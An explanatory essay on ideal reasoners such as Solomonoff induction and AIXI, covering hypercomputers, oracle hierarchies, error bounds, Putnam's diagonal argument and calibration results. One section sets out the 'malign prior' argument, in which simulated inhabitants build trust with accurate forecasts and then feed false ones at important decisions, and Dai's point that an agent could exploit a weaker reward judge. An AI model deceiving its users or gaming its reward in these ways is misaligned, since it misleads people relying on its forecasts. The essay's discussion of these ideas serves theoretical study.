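# Idealised reasoners and the assumption that no comparable hypercomputer exists in the environment

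## Ideal reasoners, hypercomputers and environments

Theories of ideal prediction and ideal choice describe how a reasoner would form beliefs and choose actions if it had unlimited time and memory. Game theorists and computer scientists use this idealised reasoner as a standard for real ones. The standard can fail when the environment contains a computer as powerful as the reasoner. Suppose an ideal predictor watches a machine print zeros and ones, and before each digit announces the probability that it will be 1. The machine contains a computer powerful enough to calculate the same probability. It prints 0 when that probability is one half or more, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never assigns a probability above one half to the digit that is printed. Giving the predictor a stronger computer doesn't help if the machine's computer is strengthened to match.

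Theorists usually exclude such a machine by assuming that nothing in the environment has computing power matching the reasoner's. The environment is everything that produces the reasoner's observations, including any other agents. The assumption also rules out an exact copy of the reasoner and any rival with equal computing power. The environment may still contain people, animals and ordinary computers of any size, and they may be cunning or hostile, because the assumption limits only what they can compute.

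### Bayesian reasoners and the realizable case

A Bayesian reasoner starts from a list of candidate environments, its hypothesis class, and gives each candidate a positive probability before any data arrive. These starting probabilities are its prior. Every candidate ν (the Greek letter nu) comes with its own forecasts. The reasoner's forecast, in the notation of Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, is the mixture ξ, an average of the candidates' forecasts weighted by their current probabilities w:

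ξ(next | past) = Σ w(ν | past) × ν(next | past)

After each observation, the reasoner multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability the candidate assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

Suppose a reasoner considers only two candidate sources. Candidate A prints only 1s, candidate B chooses each digit by tossing a fair coin, and each starts with weight 1/2. If the first three digits are 1s, A gave this run probability 1 and B gave it 1/8, so their weights become 8/9 and 1/9, and the forecast probability of another 1 rises to 17/18. If the true source instead prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the first 0 reduces A's weight to 0 and raises B's to 1. The reasoner then gives 1 a probability of 1/2 at every step, even though the pattern is obvious.

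The arithmetic in that second run is correct, but the alternating source was never in the class. Leaving it out amounts to giving it a prior of zero, and zero multiplied by anything stays zero. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on ideal learning agents, Leike (2016) likewise notes that no evidence can raise the probability of any hypothesis whose prior is zero.

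A learning problem is realizable when the true environment lies in the hypothesis class. In a realizable problem, the reasoner is guaranteed to learn to predict well, as the next section states. Leike regards realizability as a rather weak requirement when the class contains all computable environments. That judgement depends on the assumption that the environment contains no hypercomputer comparable to the reasoner. If something in the environment can also do things that no ordinary computer can, then an ordinary computer could not simulate the environment, which may therefore fall outside the class.

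### Turing machines, halting and oracles

The Turing machine gives "ordinary computer" an exact meaning. It is a mathematical model of a computer in which a finite table of rules directs a head that reads, writes and moves along a tape of unlimited length. Alan Turing devised it to prove that certain problems have no general method of solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. The model matters beyond mathematics because of a claim that Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, calls Turing's thesis. The thesis equates step-by-step mechanical procedures with those that some Turing machine can carry out. If it holds, a computing agent can compute only what some Turing machine can compute. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a written description, so we can think of Turing machines simply as programs.

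The halting problem is to find a method that determines, for any program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program is not enough, because this can confirm that it stops but never that it runs forever.

No program solves the halting problem. Suppose a program H did. Given the text of any program p, H would correctly return "halts" or "runs for ever" for p running on its own text. We could then write a program D that takes a text p, calls H on it and does the opposite, looping for ever if H returns "halts" and stopping if H returns "runs for ever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H returns for D. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, a proof that builds an object to differ from every output of a given procedure. The contrary machine at the start of this section defeats a forecaster in the same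 way.

A halting oracle is an imaginary black box that correctly determines, in one step, whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing introduced oracles of this general kind in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He did not explain how they work, except to say that an oracle is not a machine. For example, a program could be written to check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. This program stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a halting oracle could settle the conjecture without anyone checking a single number.

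A program with access to a halting oracle still cannot solve the halting problem for programs that use the same oracle, because the proof above still works if H and D both have access to it. Solving that problem requires a level-2 oracle, solving the halting problem for programs that use a level-2 oracle requires a level-3 oracle, and so on without end. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use these levels, which logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy, to measure how far beyond ordinary computation an idealised reasoner is.

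A hypercomputer is any hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary computer can settle, however large it is or however long it runs. The halting oracle is the simplest example. Perfect chess does not require a hypercomputer, because the search is enormous but finite, and a large enough ordinary computer would complete it.

*Hypercomputer*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, calls it "exceptionally unlikely" that the physical universe contains a hypercomputer. It explains that theorists use the term to ask what would follow from running an impossible program. The entry also describes a second use, in which hypercomputers are just a convenient way to set up a clean relation between agents. For example, if agent Y has an oracle one level above agent X's, Y can predict X directly. If X in turn has a stronger proof system than Y, X can prove things about Y even though it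 can't simulate Y.

The same pair shows that the assumption is relative to a particular reasoner. It holds for Y, whose environment contains only the weaker X, but fails for X. If their oracles are of the same level, it fails for both. A world may therefore contain hypercomputers and still satisfy the assumption for a reasoner that is more powerful than all of them.

### Computable, lower semicomputable, limit-computable

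A program can compute some quantities and can only approach others, while only an oracle can settle the rest. The literature on ideal reasoners depends on the differences between these three classes.

A quantity is computable if some program outputs it and stops or, for a number with endless digits, outputs it to any requested precision. For example, the square root of 2 is computable, and so is whether 91 is prime.

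A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program produces estimates that never decrease and that converge to the true value. Let h(p) be 1 if program p halts and 0 if it does not. A program can approximate h(p) from below by guessing 0, running p, and changing the guess to 1 if p halts. The guess is eventually correct for every p. But the halting proof shows that no program can determine, for every p, whether a guess of 0 will later change.

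A quantity is limit-computable if some program's guesses converge to it, even if they approach from both sides and there is no way to know how close they are. For example, a program can guess whether exactly one of two other programs halts. It runs both, starting with the guess "no", switching to "yes" when one halts, and switching back to "no" if the other halts too. The guess changes at most twice and the last guess is correct, but an observer cannot always tell which guess is the last. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer.

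Every computable quantity is lower semicomputable, and every lower semicomputable quantity is limit-computable. Halting is therefore limit-computable, but the gap between a program and an oracle remains large because the program never marks its answer as final, whereas the oracle's answer is final when it arrives. Leike and Hutter place limit-computability at the highest level that an ordinary machine can approach. They argue that an ideal agent ought to meet this standard, since an ideal that no finite computation can approximate would be useless as a guide to practical research. A theorist who wants only an upper bound on performance could reject this view of what ideals are for.

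### Program length, the Solomonoff prior and AIXI

A Bayesian reasoner still needs a prior. One much-studied choice gives more weight to simpler hypotheses and measures simplicity by program length. Fix a universal machine U. The program length K(x) of a string x, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

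A string of a million 1s has a small K because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a K close to a million bits. Choosing a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that translates between the two machines. K is limit-computable but not computable. A search that runs all programs side by side eventually finds the shortest one that prints x, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

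An environment has a program length too, that of the shortest program specifying it. The Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory of prediction in the 1960s, gives environment ν the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

so that each extra bit halves the weight. An environment whose shortest program takes 10 bits starts with about one part in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits starts with about one part in a million. No environment in the class gets zero.

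The prior can also be described by feeding U an endless series of coin tosses instead of a program. The prior probability of a string is, up to a constant factor, the chance that U's output begins with that string. A program can approach this chance from below by running U on more and more inputs for longer and longer, adding each input's probability once the string appears. The prior is therefore lower semicomputable, though Leike and Hutter note that it is not computable. Strictly, it covers the lower semicomputable environments, including some that may stop producing output partway through, but writers often shorten this to "all computable environments".

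AIXI, the ideal agent of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, adds action to this scheme of prediction. In each cycle the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward r. AIXI follows the policy π, a rule for choosing actions in every possible history, that maximises expected reward when the mixture ξ with Solomonoff-style weights supplies the expectations:

AIXI = the π that maximises E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], where ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν

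E is the expected value under ξ when the agent follows π, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. AIXI treats every computable environment as possible, gives simpler ones higher prior probability, updates on what it observes, and plans optimally given the result.

AIXI is harder to compute than the mixture ξ it plans with. The mixture is lower semicomputable, whereas AIXI is not even limit-computable. Leike and Hutter attribute this partly to ties. Two actions may have exactly the same expected value, and a procedure that can only approximate both values may never establish that they are equal. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best value need not detect ties, and Leike and Hutter prove that a version of AIXI with this tolerance is limit-computable, though still uncomputable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes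 AIXItl, an agent that an ordinary computer could run in principle because it limits programs to length l and running time t. Its computation time is of order t × 2^l, so it would need an absurdly large computer, but not a hypercomputer.

Hutter models a computable agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share a pair of tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. An environment that contained the agent's program and had the power to run it could still work out the agent's next action from the shared history, without seeing the private tape. An environment cannot do this to AIXI, because AIXI's policy is uncomputable and its environment is assumed to be computable.

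In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that this hypothesis covers every physically realizable environment, including biological intelligences, if a Turing machine can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. They describe this condition as widely accepted though not undisputed, and cite the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that consciousness may involve uncomputable physics. But the hypothesis does not cover AIXI itself. Leike describes the result as an asymmetry that places AIXI computationally above its environment and prevents the environment from containing other AIXIs. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if the environment does contain a second AIXI, it is no longer lower semicomputable. The first AIXI then assigns the true environment a prior of zero, just as the two-candidate reasoner did with the alternating source.

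## Stating the assumption and what it secures

Theorists state the assumption in several ways, and a conclusion that follows from one version may not follow from another. For the Solomonoff prior and AIXI, the assumption is that the environment is computable and the reasoner is not. Dai (2002), in the email *Re: decision theory papers*, quotes Hutter as assuming only that "the environment is sampled from a computable (but unknown!) probability distribution".

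Other models rank agents by oracle level, as Arbital does with agents X and Y, so that the agent with the stronger oracle can simulate the other. A model can also keep the reasoner's program and working memory private, so that the environment has access only to its actions. Or a theorist can avoid hypercomputers by giving the reasoner more time or memory than any rival in its world. Yudkowsky (2016) writes in *Unphysically large finite computer* that our universe might, with some cleverness, perform 10^100 computations, but that 10^(10^100) would require getting around proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. A reasoner that could perform the larger number would have more computing power than any physical rival and still be a finite machine.

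### Which wordings imply which

A computable environment is the strongest of these conditions. It puts the environment on the bottom level of the oracle ranking and the reasoner above it, and no finite rival can match a reasoner with an oracle. The weaker conditions do not imply the stronger ones. Agent Y outranks X, but Y's environment contains X's oracle and so is not computable. A reasoner with a huge finite budget is itself computable, so a larger ordinary computer could simulate it, and it keeps its advantage only while the environment contains no such computer.

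Privacy alone guarantees little, because an environment that can run a copy of the reasoner doesn't need to look inside it. But computability doesn't obviously guarantee privacy either. Suppose the contrary machine, which always prints the digit to which an ideal predictor assigns the lower probability, receives the forecast by wire instead of calculating it. The machine then only needs to compare two numbers, so checking each device in the environment separately would reveal nothing more powerful than a pocket calculator.

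The sequence of digits is still uncomputable, because every step depends on an uncomputable forecast. So the condition has to apply to the whole process that produces the observations, including anything that leaks from the reasoner. Stated that way, computability rules out the wire. Leike and Hutter build the restriction into their definition of an environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and returns probabilities for its percepts (what it observes, including rewards). The agent's program and intermediate calculations are not inputs, and a percept cannot depend on later actions.

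Dai pointed out a problem with this arrangement in reply to Hutter. Rewards come from the environment, so the environment has to judge the agent's decisions. Unless the judging part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent can find flaws in it and collect reward without achieving anything, much as drug users do. If the environment is computable and the agent is AIXI, the judging part is always less intelligent than the agent. Dai suggested moving the evaluation inside the agent. This would require a way to define goals about the hidden state of the environment, which Dai expected to be very difficult.

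### The error bound

If the environment is computable, the predictor's total error over an endless sequence of observations has a finite bound. The proof for a source of zeros and ones is short enough to give in full.

Let μ be the true source and x the digits so far. No term in the weighted sum ξ is negative, so we can drop all of them except the one for μ and get something no larger:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x)

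The proof uses realizability at this step. If μ is not in the class, the sum has no term for it, and the rest of the proof cannot make up for the missing term.

Now measure a predictor's loss on each digit as minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to the digit that appeared. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, and a confident mistake costs many. Taking logarithms in the inequality above, and using the Solomonoff weight w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), gives

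loss of ξ − loss of μ ≤ −log w(μ) = K(μ)

The mixture therefore never falls more than K(μ) bits behind a forecaster who knew the true source from the start. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves this step for any weights and every finite sequence.

To turn bits into errors of probability, average the difference in loss over the sequences that μ produces. The average is a sum, over all time steps, of the expected relative entropy between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Pinsker's inequality states that twice the squared difference between two probabilities is at most their relative entropy in natural units, and one bit is ln 2 natural units. Write ξₜ and μₜ for the probabilities that the mixture and the true source give to a 1 at step t. Then

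Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

If the shortest program for the source is K = 100 bits long, the right-hand side is 34.7, so the expected squared errors add up to at most 34.7, however long the sequence runs. The forecast can therefore be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 steps in expectation, and by 0.5 or more on at most about 139.

The bound is even simpler for a deterministic source of the same length. Its own loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. Each digit to which the mixture gave a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to this loss, so there can be at most 100 such digits. The machine on the end of the wire produces such a digit at every step. It would reach the limit for a 100-bit program after 100 digits and eventually exceed the limit for any program, which proves that no program generates its output.

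Leike and Hutter cite a related result for predictors that must name the next symbol outright. If someone who knew the true source would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E. For a noisy source with a million unavoidable errors, that allows on the order of a thousand extra errors, times a constant.

The limit of 35 depends on the choice of universal machine, because K does. If a different machine needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run the same programs, the limit could rise by about 347. The bound also counts all errors alike and does not indicate when they will occur. For AIXI, the argument covers only the percepts that follow the actions it takes, so AIXI may remain badly wrong about an action it never tries.

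In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) describes Solomonoff's choice of hypothesis class and prior as "rigorous, unique, formal, and universal". Sterkenburg disputes "universal". Computability is a very broad condition, but it is still an inductive assumption about which worlds we will meet, and he finds it hard to evaluate. He quotes a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, as far as Schervish knows, does not share the computability restrictions of statisticians. The inequality for losses partly survives this objection, since it compares the mixture with any predictor in the class on any data. The conclusion that the forecasts approach the truth does depend on the assumption.

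### Why AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class

An environment that contains a second AIXI cannot belong to AIXI's hypothesis class, the lower semicomputable environments. Suppose the class did contain such an environment, which reports the second AIXI's actions as percepts and is otherwise deterministic. At each step one percept would have probability 1 and the rest probability 0. A program could compute rising lower bounds on all these probabilities in parallel until one bound passed one half. The percept with that bound would identify the second AIXI's action. An ordinary computer could then calculate AIXI's choices, which is impossible because AIXI is uncomputable.

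How far AIXI lies above its environments depends on the details. Leike and Hutter derive upper limits for an agent with an endless future and discounted rewards. In terms of halting oracles, the following are enough:

| Agent | To choose the best action exactly | To come within a margin ε |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true environment | level-1 oracle | ordinary computer |
| AIXI, recursive definition of value | level-2 oracle | level-1 oracle |
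| AIXI, original definition of value | level-3 oracle | level-2 oracle |

The original definition is more demanding because it counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts, and determining whether a program runs forever requires an oracle. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for at least one choice of universal machine, an ordinary computer cannot compute any version of AIXI in the table. Even the limit-computable version, which is less exact and closer to its environments in computability, is therefore outside the hypothesis class.

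Prediction alone has the same gap. The mixture ξ is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to its own class. But its forecast that the next digit is 1 is the probability of the digits so far followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the digits so far. A program can approach both numbers from below, yet their ratio may rise or fall as the estimates improve. Sterkenburg proves that the forecasts are not lower semicomputable, only limit-computable. The prior's membership in its own class therefore does not show that the predictor can share an environment with a copy of itself.

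### Reasoning from impossible computers

Since nobody expects to build such a reasoner, the theory needs another justification. Arbital places hypercomputers under unbounded analysis, the method of asking what we would know how to do with unlimited computing power. In Leike and Hutter's examples, infinite computation makes chess, go and backgammon trivial. Predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting a nephew still seem difficult, so speed is not all we lack for those tasks.

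A halting oracle for ordinary programs is almost certainly physically impossible, but it is not logically contradictory. A contradiction arises when the oracle must also answer questions about programs that consult it, and the assumption keeps such programs out of the environment. Critics of the method object that a hypercomputer is impossible and that reasoning from an impossible premise will mostly produce paradoxes. They conflate physical impossibility with logical contradiction, so their objection has much force only where a theorist has dropped the assumption without saying so.

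Defenders of unbounded analysis can also reply, without relying on this distinction, that they accept only idealised procedures that are limits of bounded algorithms. An ordinary program can approximate such a procedure as closely as we like, given enough computing power. Solomonoff induction passes this test, as does searching for a proof if one exists. AIXI as originally defined fails it, at least for some universal machines, but the version that uses a margin of error and the recursive definition passes.

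Sterkenburg doubts that passing is worth much. A forecaster has to announce a probability in each round, so it must stop refining its estimate at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting forecaster is computable and, by a diagonal argument, fails on some computable sequence. If no program could make that decision, the ideal is unattainable. On this view the guarantee holds for the limit but for none of its approximations. This is a serious objection to offering the ideal as a blueprint, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what no computable predictor could greatly surpass.

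Yudkowsky recommends vast finite computers instead of hypercomputers for some purposes. A computation too large for the universe is in practice as unavailable as one that needs an oracle, and we can use it to describe relations between agents just as cleanly. It also avoids some of the mathematical problems of infinite cases, especially when the computations refer to one another.

Genewein and colleagues use the idealisation as a theoretical reference point, so nobody has to run it. They arrange machine intelligence on a continuum that passes through human-level AI to superintelligence, which they define as systems more capable than large organisations of people. They place Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, at the far end, and argue that because this endpoint is well understood, it gives some formal grounding to the study of the range below it. The assumption does no harm when the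 question concerns a single agent among computable things, and every existing AI system is computable. But one of the four routes to superintelligence they discuss is through large collectives of agents. The upper limit for one AIXI in a computable world does not apply to a society of AIXIs, because each would be outside the others' hypothesis class.

### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

The assumption limits the environment's computing power but doesn't stop the environment from being intelligent. A computable hypothesis might simulate an entire universe with civilisations in it. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the inhabitants of such universes could manipulate the Solomonoff prior for their own ends.

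Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail. The prior penalises programs for length but not running time, so a program that runs a universe from its beginning may carry more weight than one that describes a single planet. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He estimates that it would take about 16 bytes to specify the rule, a starting pattern from which intelligence could evolve and an instruction for reading off an output. He suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes of this kind.

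The inhabitants could discover that their physics is a short program. They would then realise that their world is among the hypotheses that a Solomonoff predictor in some other universe weighs. By simulating other universes, they could learn what such a predictor is likely to observe, and they could arrange the part of their world that the program reads to match those observations. Each accurate forecast would raise the weight of their hypothesis. When the predictor's owners faced an important decision, the inhabitants could supply a false forecast to steer it in their own favour.

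This plan works only if the inhabitants' hypothesis is not much longer than the honest one. The honest hypothesis has to specify our physics and pick out the camera or keyboard that supplies the data. Xu guesses that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information, so 1,000 bytes to specify a universe of manipulators is a small part of the total. The manipulators' hypothesis also needs less information to locate the predictor, since they care only about predictors that people use for important decisions.

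The error bound still holds, but it offers limited protection. If the true hypothesis takes a million bytes, or 8 million bits, the bound allows a total squared error of about 2.8 million, and one corrupted forecast adds at most 1 to that total. The manipulators need only a few errors, and they can choose when those errors occur.

Xu argues that a program which forecasts honestly and later switches to lying need not be longer than one that stays honest, because nobody has to write the switch into it. The switch results from the inhabitants' plans, which result from the simple physics.

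In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) raises a difficulty that follows from the assumption. The inhabitants live inside a computable program, so they cannot calculate the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can only simulate people who use a computable substitute. Anyone who wanted a practical substitute would probably favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that has to run a whole universe first is extremely slow. The inhabitants would then have influence only over the Solomonoff prior, which they cannot reason about.

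A commenter replies that manipulation seldom requires a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals will earn its trust without simulating the whole government. Nostalgebraist answers that some approximations leave out exactly what matters. Treating air as having no viscosity, for example, removes the thin layer around an aircraft wing that largely determines how the air and the wing interact. A prior that contains reasoners who model the same prior may be just as sensitive to small errors. I know of no calculation that settles which comparison is better.

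Cohen (2021) argues in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* that the rule that turns a simulated world into output digits leaves no trace inside that world, so the inhabitants cannot learn which of their actions affect the output. However intelligent they are, their guesses can do no better than chance. Christiano replies in the discussion that they don't need to know the rule, because they can write the same message in many places at once, for instance in star-sized clumps of matter or in the most energetic events their physics permits. He argues that they have to succeed only under a larger share of the possible rules than the share that reads one ordinary camera on Earth. The two disagree about how to count those rules, and neither derives the shares.

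In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) moved from scepticism to partial agreement. Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer inside the world is running it. We know that anything predicting our universe is part of it, but under the Solomonoff prior a program needs extra length to pick out a predictor's sensors rather than, say, a dust cloud or the inside of a star. A hypothesis about manipulators who seek out decision-makers can specify some of this information in fewer bits. Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The manipulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, have computing power to spare and contain beings who care about other universes. The hypothesis also loses weight each time an expected intervention fails to occur. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

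Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the choice of prior matters little, because any powerful predictor that thinks it is probably in a simulation could skew its forecasts towards what the simulators want. He attributes much of the problem to asking only for probabilities, when a decision-maker should also weigh how much the decision matters if the world is real. If he is right, a different prior would not remove the problem.

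In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one commenter proposes a predictor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. It keeps a version of the error bound, because it loses only a limited number of bits to any predictor within those limits. The time limit might exclude slow simulated universes, but another commenter points out that it would usually exclude our own universe too, because simulating it is so slow. The predictor might still forecast well by finding a fast approximation, but its hypothesis class would no longer contain the true environment.

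## What a predictor loses when the world can out-compute it

We can check whether a result depends on the assumption by supposing that something in the environment can calculate the reasoner's forecasts and seeing which guarantees remain. The surviving guarantees depend on how the environment uses its computing power. A hostile source calculates each forecast to print a digit that defeats it, while an indifferent source contains a hypercomputer but does not react to the reasoner.

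### Always the less likely digit

If k of the first n binary digits were 1s, Laplace's rule gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Suppose a source applies this rule to its own past output and always prints the less probable digit, or 0 if the two are equally probable.

| Digits so far | Forecast probability of 1 | Digit printed | Probability given to that digit | Loss in bits |
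|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 | 1.32 |

The forecaster loses about 4.9 bits in four steps. A coin-flipper, who gives every digit a probability of 1/2, loses exactly 4.

The source alternates for ever. Whenever it has printed equally many 0s and 1s, the forecast is a tie and the source prints 0. The extra 0 makes 1 the less likely digit, so the source prints 1 and the counts are equal again. After a thousand digits, Laplace's rule has lost about 1,004.7 bits and the coin-flipper 1,000. This gap grows only with the logarithm of the length. But a forecaster who was certain the digits would alternate, starting with 0, would have lost nothing.

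Every forecaster loses at least one bit per digit against a source that always outputs the digit to which the forecaster gives the lower probability, because that probability is never above one half. Always forecasting 1/2 keeps the loss at exactly one bit per digit, which is the lowest loss any forecaster can guarantee against such a source. The two digits are then tied at every step, and the source breaks ties by outputting 0, so this forecaster fails to predict a sequence made up only of 0s.

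The contrary source in this example uses no information from the forecaster and would print the same digits if nobody were forecasting. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) describes Solomonoff induction as a theory of passive learning, in which forecasts have no effect on what happens next. His examples are the movements of the planets and, for anyone not rich enough to move prices, the stock market. The contrary source also meets this condition, so preventing the forecaster from influencing the source does not remove the need to limit what the source can compute.

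### Putnam's argument against a universal learner

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable forecaster has a contrary source of this kind. He was criticising the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a degree of confirmation, a number that measures how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam argues in the paper, later collected as *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1979), that no such definition can match what a reasonably good judge of evidence might achieve without one.

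Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the proof as a clash between two conditions:

- If the data follow any computable pattern, the forecaster's probability for the next digit of the pattern eventually rises above one half and stays there.
- The forecaster is computable.

Putnam thought that human inductive practice would eventually detect any computable pattern, so a formal reconstruction of that practice should too. The second condition ensures that the reconstruction is a method someone could follow.

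For any forecaster that meets the second condition, we can write a program that runs the forecaster and always prints a digit to which the forecaster gives a probability of one half or less. Because the forecaster is computable, the program can always find the next digit, and its output is a computable pattern. But the forecaster never gives the next digit a probability above one half, so it fails the first condition.

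This argument does not require a hypercomputer. For a computable reasoner, an ordinary computer is already a rival of equal power.

Putnam's own second condition was weaker, requiring only that we can compute how many further confirming digits would raise the forecast above one half. Even this lets a hostile source keep up a pattern until the forecaster has become confident, then break it, and repeat the process for ever.

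Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume any order among the observed individuals. For ordered data he would consider only laws of finite span, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols immediately before it. One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that red objects occupy the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap said no physicist would take such a law seriously. In effect he gave up the first condition. This is a reasonable choice for physics, but Laplace's rule still fails because it cannot learn the sequence 010101…, which follows a law of span one.

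Putnam preferred a method that takes hypotheses as people propose them and always accepts the earliest one that the data have not refuted. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg argues that this method is in the same position as the Bayesian one. If a program generates the proposals, the whole method is computable and has a contrary source, whose pattern the program never proposes. If no program generates them, the method's power comes from whoever makes the proposals.

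### Forecasts that are wrong on average

A forecaster can be wrong about particular days and still be reliable on average. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, gives the usual definition of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a forecast close to 30%, and likewise for every other value.

Dawid proved that every Bayesian forecaster assigns a prior probability of 1 to being calibrated. He also pointed out that such forecasters cannot correct for past miscalibration without breaking their own updating rules. He doubted that any prior could be calibrated on every possible sequence, but left the question open.

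Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in one page that no forecaster can be calibrated in every environment. He let the chance of rain depend on the forecast a. The chance is a + 1/2 if a is at most 1/2, and 1 − a if a is larger. It therefore rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. No value of a equals the resulting chance of rain, so any forecast used infinitely often is miscalibrated.

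Dawid published a different proof the same year and concluded that "there is no universal algorithm" for induction (quoted in Sterkenburg). *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) presents the result using the source from the Laplace example, which prints 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. This version also covers a forecaster who never announces the same number twice, leaving no repeated value to check, because it sorts forecasts into only two groups, those below one half and the rest. At least one group must contain infinitely many forecasts. Every digit is 1 in the low group and 0 in the high group, so the average error in either group is at least one half.

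For Laplace's rule, one group is the forecasts on odd-numbered steps, which are all exactly 1/2 and are never followed by a 1. The other is the forecasts on even-numbered steps, which are 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on, and are always followed by a 1.

A coarser test would miss this failure. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) discusses forecasts that approach 1/2 from both sides, and notes that when a test groups all forecasts near 1/2 together, about half the digits are 1s, which matches the forecasts. The impossibility result therefore depends on a test that separates forecasts just below 1/2 from the rest. It also applies only to deterministic forecasts, since *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) reports that a forecaster who randomises can guarantee calibration on every sequence.

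Schervish showed that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) strengthens this result with a game in which two players take turns adding finite blocks of digits to an infinite sequence. The first player may write anything. The second always writes whichever digit the forecaster considers less likely, and continues until the average error in one of the two groups is at least 1/4. He can do this on every turn, however well the forecaster did before, so the average errors never settle towards zero. Topologists call a set of sequences negligible if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it, so the set of sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated is negligible.

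A topologically negligible set of sequences can have probability 1. For example, if the digits come from a fair coin, someone who always forecasts 1/2 is calibrated with probability 1, but only on a negligible set of sequences. We therefore cannot infer from Belot's result how often to expect failure. His worry is about the Bayesian's certainty of success. Every prior produces this certainty, even when the source can out-compute the forecaster, so it is no evidence that the assumption holds.

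### Powerful predictors need long programs

Legg (2018) shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, whose results date from 2006, that the contrary sequence in Putnam's proof is not much more complicated than the predictor it defeats. Putnam's proof left open the possibility that the sequence was so complicated that we could ignore it. A program can produce the sequence by running the predictor and printing the opposite of each prediction, so a predictor with a 1,000-bit program fails on a sequence whose program is at most 1,000 bits plus a constant.

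Legg's predictors guess a single next digit at each step, and they learn a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes on it. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

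Suppose a predictor of length K bits learns every sequence that has a program of n bits or fewer. It never learns the sequence that contradicts each of its predictions, so the shortest program for that sequence must be longer than n bits. That program is at most K bits plus a constant, so K must be at least n minus a constant.

Predictors of about this length do exist. Legg builds one by giving it h, the number of programs of n bits or fewer that produce endless output. To predict the digit after the first k, it runs all programs of that length side by side until h of them have each printed k + 1 digits. It then picks one whose output matches the data so far and uses that program's next digit as its prediction. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs can print k + 1 digits, so the predictor learns every sequence they generate. Writing down h takes about n bits. No general method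 can calculate h, so someone has to supply it.

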